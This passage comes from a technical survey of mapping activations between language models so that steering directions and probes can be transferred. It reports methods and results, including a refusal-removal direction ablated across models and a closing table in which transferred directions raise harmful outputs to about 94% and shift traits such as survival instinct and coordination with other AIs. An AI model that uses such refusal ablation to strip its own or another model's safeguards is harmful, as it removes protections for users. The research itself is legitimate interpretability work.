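YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, and M = UVᵀ.

The Procrustes map leaves out the stretches, which are in Σ, and has no λ to choose. If the widths differ, or there are fewer texts than dimensions, M should use only the columns of U and V that have a non-zero entry in Σ. M then rotates within the subspace that the data match up and sends the rest to zero. The centred activations from 1,000 texts span at most 999 dimensions, so a source model of width 4,096 would lose most of its dimensions. A rotation preserves lengths, so the strength of a transferred steering direction has to be set separately.

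Either method can start with a reduction to principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Take the top k in each model as the columns of P_s and P_t, fit a small k × k matrix B between the two sets of coordinates, and put it together as

M = P_t·B·P_sᵀ.

With k = 300, B has 90,000 entries, while a full map from width 4,096 to width 3,584 has 14.7 million, so fitting B takes fewer texts. However, M erases any part of the tool that lies outside the source's top components. The ratio ‖P_sᵀd‖²/‖d‖² gives the share of a direction d that remains, and one line of code can compute it before B is fitted.

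(There are also methods that fit no matrix and describe each activation by its similarity to a shared set of anchor texts.)

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose four texts have the source activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the target activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). The means are zero, so no centring is needed. Here

XᵀX = diag(2, 2) and YᵀX = diag(4, 1),

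where diag(a, b) is the matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by b. Least squares, which is ridge regression with λ = 0, gives M = diag(2, 0.5) and reproduces every target activation exactly. For Procrustes, U and V are both the identity matrix, so M is the identity and changes nothing.

Least squares maps the steering direction (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), and Procrustes leaves it unchanged. The angle between the two results is 31 degrees (cosine 0.86). The Procrustes direction would probably still steer the target model the right way, but about a quarter of its squared length is perpendicular to the least-squares direction.

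Least squares wins here because the stretch is real and the data have no noise. In practice, some of the stretches that a regression finds are accidents of the sample, and a rotation can't pick those up. There is also a compromise, which whitens each model's activations (rescales them to have equal variance in every direction), fits a rotation between the whitened sets, and then restores the target's own variances:

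M = C_t^{1/2}·R·C_s^{−1/2},

where C_s and C_t are the two covariance matrices and R is the rotation. In the example this gives diag(2, 0.5) again.

A probe needs a different conversion from a steering direction. Suppose a probe in the source model has weights (1, 1), so it gives the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) a score of 1 each. If their counterparts in the target are (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), the target's probe needs weights (0.5, 2) to give the same scores. In general, a steering direction is multiplied by M, and probe weights are multiplied by the transpose of M⁻¹. Here, (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) as a steering direction and (0.5, 2) as a probe, and these two vectors are 62 degrees apart. The two conversions are identical when M is a rotation, which is one practical advantage of the Procrustes map.

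### Checking the map on held-out text

A map should be judged on texts that played no part in the fit. Tokens from one text resemble each other, so whole texts should go to one side of the split or the other. Armstrong and colleagues also keep the English and Spanish versions of a question on the same side. They score the map by

R² = 1 − Σ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²,

where ŷᵢ is the map's prediction and ȳ the mean target activation for that domain. A score of 0.47 means that the squared error is 53% of what one would get by always guessing the domain's mean. A negative score is worse than guessing the mean. The table gives their averages over all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models. The kernel map is a non-linear one, and the last column is a control in which they shuffled the pairing between the two models' activations.

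| Relative depth | Linear, 5,400 prompts | Linear, 600 prompts | Kernel, 5,400 prompts | Linear, 600 shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.53 | −1.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.45 | −1.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.40 | −1.08 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.41 | −1.18 |

The two models' middle layers correspond linearly, although Gorbett and Jana's output-head test found almost no linear correspondence there. The fit gets worse with depth, and a useful map between late layers requires far more than 600 prompts.

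Like CKA, R² mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most, so a high value is little evidence that the map preserves one particular direction. Armstrong and colleagues use a second label-free check that measures the map's effect on the target model's output. They replace the target's activation at the last token with the mapped source activation, rescaled to the original length, and measure how much the target's next-token probabilities change. When several source models were available for a refusal direction, picking the one that changed these probabilities least raised average recovery from 54% to 67%. Picking the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

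### Whether a rotation is enough

Puri and colleagues compared five ways of connecting various models to the labelled dictionary of a sparse autoencoder and found that Procrustes worked best overall. In one test, they used the map to find a known neuron in a Llama model from texts about the neuron's concept. They scored this test by the average of 1/rank, so a score of 1 means the right neuron always came first.

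| Texts used for the fit | Unpenalised regression | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 500,000 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The regression's collapse with more data is strange. One likely reason is that the dictionary has about 16,000 features, many of which are almost never active, and an unpenalised regression can give such features enormous weights. Ridge regression is designed to prevent this, but Puri and colleagues did not test it. Their result is a good reason to include a penalty, but it doesn't show that a rotation works better than a properly fitted linear map.

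Murphy and Brostow make that comparison in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. Most of their maps do not pair activations on texts. They pair words, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. For a chosen layer, they measure how a small change to the activation there would change the model's final activations, at that token and later ones, and average this over many passages. From the average they can compute, for any word, the direction at that layer that most raises the word's score in the output. So "dog" has one vector in each model, and these two vectors form a pair. If J is the averaged matrix of sensitivities and u the word's vector in the output head, the word's vector at the layer is

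v = Jᵀu.

Before fitting a map, Murphy and Brostow measured how similar the vectors were across 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, using 1,456 words that are single tokens in every model. The average debiased CKA between models of different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. Part of this agreement comes from the output heads, whose vectors score 0.64 on their own.

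To test steering, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words that share no stem with the first set. They tested 56 ordered pairs drawn from 17 of the models, and the two models in each pair came from different families. At half depth, the transferred vector made the intended word the top prediction in 95.5% of cases, compared with 91.7% when ridge regression was used for the transfer and 98.2% for the target model's own vector.

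Side effects are a harder test. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow recorded how each vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words and computed the rank correlation with the changes from the target's own vector:

| Map | Half depth | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Whitened rotation | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |

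The paper's headline result is that the rotation's correlations are 92% of those for ridge regression. This ratio measures the rotation against the best linear map, so it is different from recovery, which measures a transferred tool against the native one. The two can differ widely. When Murphy and Brostow rotated word vectors into image classifiers that had never been trained on text, the rotation achieved 84% of what ridge regression did, but only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector.

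A correlation of 0.72 to 0.78 between language models also leaves a good deal of the native vector's side effects unexplained. The result closest to an ordinary tool transfer is lower still. Murphy and Brostow transferred steering directions for seven personality traits between instruction-tuned models, using a rotation fitted on activations for isolated words. Averaged over 12 ordered pairs of models, the transferred directions had 57% of the native direction's effect, with an interval from 38% to 78%.

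They also report the only available measurement of how reducing the dimension affects transfer. In a model that answers questions about photographs, a transferred vector made the model name a different object in 87% of tests with the full rotation and in 74% with a rotation of rank 300.

The whitened rotation almost closes the gap to ridge regression, which shows that a rotation alone leaves out something linear, but not what kind of distortion it is. Murphy and Brostow conclude that it is rescaling along each model's own axes, rather than shear, but their result doesn't rule out shear. If the target's activations equal A times the source's, for any invertible matrix A, a whitened rotation recovers A exactly, including any shear in it.

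### Why two models might differ by a rotation

Murphy and Brostow's explanation begins with normalisation. Without it, a model could stretch its residual stream and undo the stretch in the next layer's weights, so the angles between its directions would be arbitrary. RMSNorm prevents this. For example, scaling the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to length 1 gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If the model first stretches its stream by diag(2, 0.5), the results are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.97, 0.24). To undo the stretch, the next layer would need a matrix that keeps the first two vectors unchanged and maps the third back to (0.71, 0.71). This is impossible, because a matrix that keeps (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged keeps every vector unchanged. Murphy and Brostow prove that the next layer can undo only rotations, possibly combined with one overall change of scale. LayerNorm permits one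 further change, which does not affect the word vectors.

(The identifiability argument allows any invertible matrix because it concerns the state after the last normalisation, where only the output head reads the vector.)

The proof concerns one model at a time. It shows that a model's angles are not arbitrary, so comparing them with another model's is meaningful. As Murphy and Brostow acknowledge, it doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have the same angles. They suggest that the Platonic hypothesis could explain this, because if convergence makes all the lengths and angles match, the models can differ only by a rotation. They don't test this. They did train image classifiers with a different component in place of LayerNorm, and rotations did no worse, but the replacement also permits only a restricted set of rotations and reflections, so the experiment doesn't distinguish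 between the explanations.

### What a non-linear map adds

Two models might also correspond in a way that no matrix can express. Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a kernel map, which predicts

ŷ(x) = mean_target + Σ aᵢ·exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

a weighted sum in which training texts close to x count most. The fit determines the vectors aᵢ, and γ sets how quickly a text's influence fades with distance. As the table of R² values shows, it gains 0.05 to 0.07 over the linear map at every depth.

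Despite this gain, the kernel map transfers tools little better than the linear map. With maps fitted on ordinary questions, recovery when adding a refusal direction was 54% for both. For a direction that picks out true answers, it was 74% with the kernel map and 77% with the linear one. For removing refusal, it was 88% with the kernel map and 71% with the linear one, but the intervals overlap widely and the kernel results come from a single random seed.

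Armstrong and colleagues also tested directly for curvature. If the true correspondence were strongly curved, a linear map fitted only to a text's nearest neighbours should predict that text better than one global map. The local maps did worse with 25 to 400 neighbours, and better by at most 0.02 with 800 to 1,600.

A non-linear map is also awkward to use on a finished direction. A matrix turns d into M·d regardless of the starting point, but the result of a non-linear map depends on it. For example, squaring turns the step from 0 to 1 into a step of 1, and the step from 3 to 4 into a step of 7. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by mapping the activations from the prompts that define the tool, then taking the difference of means. Someone who has only the finished direction can't do that. The same problem applies to neural networks trained as maps, such as the autoencoder that Oozeer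 and colleagues used for steering directions.

Fitting on more text usually improves the map more than changing the type of map. At half depth, going from 600 to 5,400 prompts raised the linear map's R² by 0.20, while switching to a kernel map with the same 5,400 prompts added 0.06.

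## Choosing the text on which the map is fitted

Fitting a map on more text usually makes it more accurate, but the extra text may not help a particular tool. A regression can learn how the target represents harmfulness only from texts that differ in harmfulness. To measure how much the choice of text matters, Armstrong and colleagues fitted several maps for each pair of models, each on different text, and transferred the same tools through all of them.

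### Three tools and five sets of text

The experiments used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi), with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as a source for the ten others, which makes 110 ordered pairs.

The first of the three tools is the refusal direction, and the second is a correctness direction, used to answer multiple-choice questions. They ran the source model on 50 labelled questions, each followed by one candidate answer at a time. For each question, they subtracted the mean activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged these differences to get the direction. The tool picks the candidate whose activation has the largest dot product with this direction. They tested it on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on 400 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite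 common misconceptions. The third tool is a sentiment probe, built from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews, with its threshold halfway between the two class means.

Armstrong and colleagues fitted the general map only on the 5,400 ordinary questions, which cover nine domains, including arithmetic, programming and law. For other maps, they added texts of the kind the tool works on, which they call task prompts. For refusal, these were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions; for sentiment, 256 film reviews; and for correctness, 200 questions per dataset with all their candidate answers. The regression used no labels, including those marking which answers were right. None of the task prompts were used to build the tool or in the evaluation.

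The table gives recovery in per cent for refusal and correctness. For sentiment it gives accuracy, and the native probes averaged 89.5%.

| Text used to fit the map | Adding refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| General questions and task prompts | 102 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| Task prompts only | 101 | 87 | 99 | 88.8 |
| General questions and similar text from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
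| Grade-school mathematics only | 2 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |

These are averages over five random seeds, except for the row with task prompts only, which uses one seed. Each seed used new prompts for both the tool and the map. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect.

One pair of models illustrates the difference between 54% and 102%. Armstrong and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to computer programming while steering it with a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B. When they transferred the direction through the general map, Llama listed the jobs as usual. When they used a map fitted on text that included task prompts, Llama refused in the same words as it did under its own refusal direction.

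The 102% comes from a single steering strength for each target. Over the whole range of strengths, measured with one seed, the transferred direction had 95% of the native effect with task prompts and 67% without them. The target's own direction reaches only 96% by this measure when it is also computed from unit-length activations. Most of the 5-point shortfall with task prompts is therefore due to the scaling of the activations rather than the map.

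Fitting the map on task prompts helped less with removing refusal, where recovery rose from 71% to 82%. Ablation removes the same direction from every layer's output, although the map was fitted at only one layer. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map at each layer and removed that layer's own transferred direction, they recovered 101% of the effect of the target model's own per-layer directions.

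On ARC, a recovery of zero means that the tool does as well as the model does without it, if we take the answer to which the model gives the highest probability per token. Gemma-2-9B gets 64% of the ARC questions right this way and 85% with its native direction. Picking one of the four answers at random would get 25% right, a recovery of −186%. A recovery of 16% would correspond to about 67% correct, so even the general map preserves a good deal of the direction, but it hardly improves on the model's accuracy without the tool.

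That result is still surprising, because 600 of the general questions came from ARC. Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the format, since the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the general text contains only questions. Text on the right subject can therefore fail to cover a tool that is applied to a different kind of input. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because the general text also contained TruthfulQA questions without answers, and recovery on TruthfulQA was 77%. The gap is probably partly because, without a tool, the models do much worse on TruthfulQA (29% to 47% correct), so even a rough direction raises their scores.

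Someone who doesn't have the original data can fit the map on similar text from elsewhere. Yelp reviews worked almost as well as film reviews for sentiment. For refusal, harmful prompts and ordinary instructions from two other collections gave 88% recovery.

### How many texts a tool needs

For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the 5,400 general questions brought average recovery to 102%, and using all 512 task prompts did no better. Of the 500 runs with 32 prompts (100 model pairs with five seeds each), 97% recovered at least 80%. The weakest run recovered 44%, compared with 67% for the weakest run with all the task prompts. Most of the weakest 32-prompt runs had Llama-3.2-1B as the target. The native direction raises refusal by only about 50 percentage points in that model, so a given loss is a larger share of the effect.

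The other tools improved more slowly. The sentiment column in the next table gives the transferred probe's accuracy minus the native probe's, in percentage points.

| Task texts added (questions per dataset, or reviews) | ARC recovery (%) | TruthfulQA recovery (%) | Sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 77 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 43 | 90 | −4.1 |
| 25 | 65 | 93 | −4.0 |
| 50 | 77 | 95 | −1.7 |
| 100 | 83 | 97 | −1.3 |
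| 200 questions or 256 reviews | 88 | 98 | +0.2 |

The 32 prompts can matter so much next to 5,400 questions because ridge regression depends on the sum of squared deviations along a direction, and a text far from the mean adds much more to that sum than one close to it. If the 32 prompts each lie 0.3 from the mean along the refusal direction, they contribute 32 × 0.09, or about 2.9. The 5,400 questions would contribute the same amount if each lay only 0.023 from the mean.

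The added texts therefore have to differ from one another in the relevant respect. In the first of the five seeds, the small sets of reviews happened to contain only positive ones, and the probe's accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of reviews. Getting a balanced set takes some knowledge of which texts are which, even if the regression never receives a label. (For refusal, sorting prompts into harmful and harmless is all the labelling a native direction needs, so one can also rebuild the direction in the target from the same 32 prompts.)

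### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues derive a score for how well the fitting text covers a tool. They begin by assuming that the two models do correspond linearly, both on the fitting text and on the prompts that define the tool:

h_target = A·h_source + b + noise.

A is the true matrix, which nobody knows, and the noise averages zero whatever the source activation is. If d is the source's direction, the native direction in the target is A·d on average. Ridge regression estimates A from the centred source activations X. Substituting the assumption into its formula gives, again on average,

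M = A·S, with S = XᵀX·(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.

The transferred direction is therefore A·S·d instead of A·d. The matrix S is the ridge penalty's shrinking, which keeps the fraction s/(s + λ) along each principal direction of the source data. The coverage score is the share of d's length that remains:

c = ‖S·d‖ / ‖d‖.

It is close to 1 if the texts vary widely along every part of d. If they don't vary along d at all, it is 0 and the map turns the tool into a zero vector.

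The proposition bounds the angle θ between the average transferred direction and the average native one:

sin θ ≤ κ·√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖·‖d‖ / ‖A·d‖.

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The proof is short. The transfer loses the vector A·(d − S·d). Along each principal direction, S keeps s/(s + λ) of d and loses λ/(s + λ), and the squares of these two fractions add up to at most 1. It follows that

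‖S·d‖² + ‖d − S·d‖² ≤ ‖d‖²,

so the lost part of d has a length of at most ‖d‖·√(1 − c²). A can stretch that part by at most ‖A‖. Dividing by the length of the native direction, ‖A·d‖, gives the bound on the sine.

The factor κ depends on the tool and the pair of models. It equals 1 if A is a rotation, and it is large if A stretches other directions much more than d, because a small error in d can then become a large one in the target. For refusal, c averaged 0.995 with task prompts. If A stretched some other direction ten times as much as d, κ would be 10, and even with that coverage the bound would only guarantee an angle below about 87 degrees, which is a very weak guarantee.

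The other weak point is the assumption that A exists. The proposition doesn't apply if the correspondence between the two models is curved where the tool operates. A kernel map gives only a small gain, which suggests that the curvature is mild for these models, at least on the general questions.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose the source activations have the scatter matrix XᵀX = diag(100, 1), the penalty λ is 10, and the tool is d = (0.6, 0.8). The fitting text varies a lot along the first coordinate and very little along the second, where most of the tool lies. Then

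S = diag(100/110, 1/11) ≈ diag(0.91, 0.09), and S·d ≈ (0.55, 0.07).

The length of S·d is 0.55, and since d has length 1, c is also 0.55. If A is the identity, the native direction is (0.6, 0.8), which lies 53 degrees from the first axis. The transferred direction lies 8 degrees from that axis, so the two directions are about 45 degrees apart. This is within the proposition's bound of 57 degrees for κ = 1.

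Adding text that varies along the second coordinate can raise that coordinate's entry in the scatter matrix to 100 as well. S then keeps 0.91 of both coordinates, so S·d is (0.55, 0.73) and c is 0.91. The transferred direction is slightly short but points exactly the right way. Its length doesn't matter for steering, because the user sets the strength separately. The proposition would still allow an error of 25 degrees, because c also falls when both coordinates shrink equally.

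A more direct check is the angle φ between d and S·d, which takes one more line of code. The argument behind the proposition also gives

sin θ ≤ κ·sin φ,

and this bound is never looser than the one with c. In the example, φ is 45 degrees before the new text and zero after it.

The example also shows that adding the wrong text can make a direction worse. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, at a fixed penalty, more text can only lower a bound on the error, and they conclude that recovery must rise as task prompts are added. But suppose the scatter had started as diag(1, 1). S would keep 0.09 of both coordinates, so the average direction would be very short but correctly aimed. Adding text that raises only the first entry to 100 would lower the bound but turn the direction by 45 degrees. In practice the first map would also be noisy, because it is fitted to text with so little variation, and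 averaging hides this noise. Still, a large amount of general text can't be relied on to make up for a lack of text that varies along the tool.

### How well the score predicts recovery

Armstrong and colleagues computed c for more than 16,000 runs, each with one tool, pair, map and seed. The rank correlation between c and recovery was 0.67 for refusal, 0.71 for ARC and 0.68 for TruthfulQA. For sentiment, the correlation with the accuracy gap was 0.45. Recovery averaged 99% in refusal runs with c of at least 0.95 and 4% in those with c below 0.8.

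It would be a mistake to use 0.95 as a general pass mark, because the same score goes with very different recoveries for different tools. The average scores were:

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics only | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| General questions | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| General questions and similar text from other datasets | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
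| General questions and task prompts | 0.995 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Refusal recovered only 54% at an average c of 0.88, while ARC recovered 88% at 0.83. The score is better suited to comparing sets of text for the same tool than to comparing different tools. Apart from the choice of λ, it needs only the source model's activations, so one can test candidate texts with a provisional λ before running the target model.

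If the prompts that define the tool are available, one can instead run them through both models and compute the map's R² on them, which also needs no labels from the target. Armstrong and colleagues found that this R² predicted recovery about as well as c did, with a correlation of 0.74 for refusal. But someone who has only the finished direction can compute c and not this R².

### Why maps fail on a new subject

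Coverage may also explain an earlier, more discouraging result. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps from five source models to four smaller targets, using 200 questions from one subject for each map. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average R² of 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions and −3.83 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Maps fitted on GSM8K averaged 0.26 on new GSM8K problems and −1.73 on TruthfulQA. R² collapsed in all 20 model pairs. The researchers concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces, and that a map needs training data from the domain where it will be used.

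The newer experiments reproduce the failure on a larger scale. At half depth, maps fitted on one of the nine domains averaged an R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. R² was negative for 90% of the 72 pairings of a fitting domain with a different test domain. The lowest value, −3.82, came from fitting on TruthfulQA and testing on GSM8K, and is almost identical to the earlier figure. But a single map fitted on all nine domains averaged 0.47, and in each domain it scored at most 0.12 below the map fitted on that domain alone.

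One matrix works about as well across all the domains as nine separate matrices do, provided that the fitting text includes every domain. This result is compatible with the claim that the domains occupy orthogonal subspaces. If two domains were orthogonal, a map fitted on one would contain no information about the other, but a single matrix could still be right for both. Orthogonality would then be an extreme case of missing coverage. The failures don't establish orthogonality, however, because a ridge map also fails on directions that the fitting text covers only weakly.

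A map can get a strongly negative R² in a new domain just by missing a shift in the mean, so the scores that *Thinking in Different Spaces* describes as active interference don't show that the map does something harmful there. Suppose a coordinate of the target has mean 0 in the fitting domain, and mean 2 and variance 1 in the new one. A map that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 4 + 1 = 5 in the new domain. Predicting the new domain's mean would give an error of 1, so R² is 1 − 5/1 = −4. This kind of error shifts all predictions equally. It would make a probe's threshold wrong, but it cancels in a difference of means, so a steering direction might still work.

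The same paper tests different layers for one pair of models and finds the collapse worst in the target model's middle layers. A map fitted on TruthfulQA and tested on GSM8K has an average R² of −11.5 there, compared with −3.1 near the end. The paper's explanation, that wrong activations corrupt the later computation, can't be right, because R² compares predicted and actual activations at the layer itself, before later layers process them. The domain means may instead lie further apart in the middle layers, relative to the variation within each domain.

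A map fitted on varied text still predicts poorly in a domain missing from that text. When Armstrong and colleagues left out one domain and fitted a map on the other eight, R² on the missing one averaged −0.62. This is better than the −1.94 of the single-domain maps but worse than guessing the mean.

### When general text is enough, and what coverage leaves out

Some tools transfer through maps fitted on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit maps for transferring truthfulness and sentiment tools. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of a native probe's above-chance performance, although steering kept a smaller share of its effect in 11 of 12 pairs. Almost any varied collection of text probably covers these two concepts to some extent. Requests for help with a crime are rare in ordinary text, so how well a refusal direction transfers depends more on the text one adds.

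A good coverage score doesn't identify which models to pair. Among the refusal transfers through the general map, c had almost no correlation with recovery across pairs (−0.05), even though average recovery ranged from 12% with Qwen2.5-7B as the target to 81% with Gemma-2-2B. The score describes the source, the text and the tool, but doesn't measure κ or how closely the two models correspond. The exception was ARC with task prompts, where c did rank the pairs (0.71) because larger source models both covered the task better and transferred more. The label-free check on the target's next-token probabilities is more useful for choosing a source.

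The user also has to know what kind of text the tool will operate on. A low c indicates that the fitting text is unsuitable, but not what is missing from it. In the ARC case, someone would have had to realise that the text needed candidate answers rather than more science questions. This is harder for a tool whose purpose is vague, such as a direction for deception, which might matter in long conversations that look nothing like the examples used to build it. If the fitting text resembles only those examples, c can be high even though nobody has tested the map on such conversations.

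In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) use "coverage" differently, to mean how much of a new probe's direction lies in the space spanned by a bank of several probes. A probe with low coverage can still transfer well. Their probe for privacy violations had a coverage of only 1.4%, but when they transferred it from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through an ordinary map of the full activations, it reached an AUROC of 0.952 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.929 in Mistral-7B.

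## Transferring a steering direction

Given a map M, converting a steering direction d takes a single multiplication, M·d. The user also has to decide how long to make the resulting vector, at which layer and tokens of the target model to add it, and whether to transfer from a small model to a large one or the reverse. Several groups published such transfers in 2025, and nearly all reported success. However, some fitted the map on the same texts that define the concept, which makes success almost automatic.

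### Converting and rescaling the direction

A steering direction is the difference between two activations, so the map's offset b cancels and only M applies. But *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* transfers a direction d as M·d + b. If M is the identity and b is (0, 3), the direction (1, 0) becomes (1, 3), which is 72 degrees off. Its opposite, (−1, 0), becomes (−1, 3), so the two results are 37 degrees apart instead of 180. The paper's transfers still worked, perhaps because b was short compared with M·d, but there is no reason to keep b.

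The direction to convert is normally the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker found that, within a single model, the best steering direction lies closer to the difference of means than the best probing direction does. When both the difference of means and a probe's weights are available in the source model, the difference of means is therefore the better choice to put through the map, even if the probe's weights detect the concept better.

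The length of M·d has little meaning, because a ridge penalty shortens it and the target's activations may be much larger or smaller than the source's. The usual remedy is to bring the vector to length 1 and set the strength separately:

h → h + a·r·(M·d)/‖M·d‖,

where r is the typical length of the target's activations at that layer and a is the size of the push as a fraction of it. Say the source's activations have a length of about 50 and d has length 5, a push of 10%. If the target's activations have a length of about 400 and M·d comes out at length 12, adding it as it is gives a push of only 3%. A 10% push needs length 40.

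*Viscot-steer* (2026), which transfers directions between models that process both images and text, instead gives the converted vector the length it had in the source. In the example, that would be a push of about 1%. The method fits no map between the models. It resamples the vector's frequencies to match the target's width, much as one changes the sampling rate of a sound recording. But the order of entries in an activation is an arbitrary result of training, unlike the order of samples in a recording, so between unrelated models the resampled vector should do no better than a random one of the same length.

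### Choosing the layer

The target layer has to be one where steering changes the model's behaviour, but it need not be at the same relative depth as the source layer. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello and colleagues tried various layers and strengths in two Gemma-2 models, looking for a layer that worked in each before they fitted the map. They recommend similar relative depths, but all the maps they list run from layer 20 to layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model's 26 layers and 48% of the way through the larger model's 42.

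A mapping can also use several source layers at once. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a small network called MATCHA that predicts each target layer from a weighted mixture of all the source layers, with weights computed afresh for each prompt. A projection shared by all layers, followed by a small non-linear network, then converts the mixture to the target's coordinates. They trained MATCHA on last-token activations from about 1,000 conversations, for 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers at roughly corresponding depths. Restricting MATCHA to one source layer worsened every retrieval score.

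The mixture accounts for only part of the improvement over earlier methods. On one retrieval score, for models of similar size, MATCHA reached 0.83, compared with 0.54 for Command-V, an earlier method that pairs layers by relative depth and fits a separate regression for each pair. When Sudakov and colleagues kept MATCHA's training but fixed the layers by relative depth, the score was 0.73, so nearly two thirds of the gain came from something other than the choice of layers. A likely reason is that a map shared by all layers is trained on many more pairs of activations than a map for one layer.

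Sudakov and colleagues report that MATCHA also transferred a steering intervention and a probe better than every method they compared it with. But it is less convenient for transferring a finished direction, because its weights depend on the prompt and part of it is non-linear.

### Choosing the strength and the tokens

There is no accepted formula for the steering strength. Too small a push has no effect, and too large a push makes the model write nonsense. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, multiplied their vectors by 20 in the three smaller GPT-2 models and by 4 in the largest. Tuning the strength requires a way to score the target model's behaviour, but no labelled activations from that model.

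If researchers try ten strengths for the transferred direction and report only the best result, they need to try the same ten for the native direction and any random direction, because more attempts make a good result more likely. Plotting the results at all the strengths, as both Lee and colleagues and Bello and colleagues do, makes it harder to exaggerate the transfer than reporting a single number does.

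The right strength also depends on how many tokens receive the vector. Contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, adds it at every token, while another, representation engineering, may add it only at the last token of the prompt. For a 50-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the first method adds the vector about 150 times and the second adds it once, so a strength that suits one will usually be wrong for the other.

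Some tasks call for steering only part of the time. *Viscot-steer* applies a reasoning direction while the model writes out its reasoning and a direction for locating objects in a picture while the model gives the coordinates of a box, because each direction could disturb the other task. Sadeghi and Becker test a gated version of their "unknown" direction, which they apply only to questions that a probe has flagged. Judging a transfer also requires knowing what the direction's labels contain. For the "unknown" direction, questions on which the model abstained make up 68% to 92% of the positive examples, depending on the model, and wrong answers make up the rest. The direction therefore mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly, so its transfer should be judged by how often the target model abstains.

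### From small to large, or the reverse

Moving a direction from a small model to a large one saves the most when the tool took a lot of resources to build. The smaller model's width limits such a transfer, but only partly. The smaller Gemma-2 model has activations of width 2,304 and the larger one 3,584, so a linear map from the first can only produce vectors in a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions. A random direction in the larger model would have a cosine of about 0.80 with the closest vector in that subspace. The cosine would be 0.50 for a transfer from Qwen2-0.5B (width 896) to Qwen2-7B (width 3,584). Concept directions aren't random, and those that both models represent may well lie inside the subspace.

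A map from a larger model to a smaller one can reach every dimension of the smaller model, but it has to send some of the larger model's dimensions to zero. A steering direction survives if it lies mostly outside those dimensions. Lee and colleagues transferred steering directions both ways among Llama-3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found that most of them behaved much like directions found in the target model itself.

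### Maps fitted on the concept's own texts

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broadest early experiments in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They transferred directions for eleven concepts between the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using each model as a source for the other two. Their map was a matrix fitted by least squares, with no penalty and no offset. They first fitted it on the contrasting texts that define the concept being transferred, then on the texts for a different concept.

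The table shows averages over the six ordered pairs, for the eight concepts where the native direction had a sizeable effect. The first four rows give the probability, in per cent, of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour. Myopic reward means preferring a smaller reward now, and corrigibility means accepting changes to one's goals. Another language model scored happiness and fear from 0 to 10. For gendered terms, steering aims to lower the figure.

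| Measure | No tool | Native direction | Map from the same concept | Map from another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 19.9 | 39.6 | 39.2 | 41.2 |
| Corrigibility | 66.6 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 79.9 |
| Myopic reward | 61.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 72.6 |
| Survival instinct | 45.0 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 57.7 |
| Harmful outputs (%) | 1.3 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 |
| Gendered terms (%) | 78.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 42.3 |
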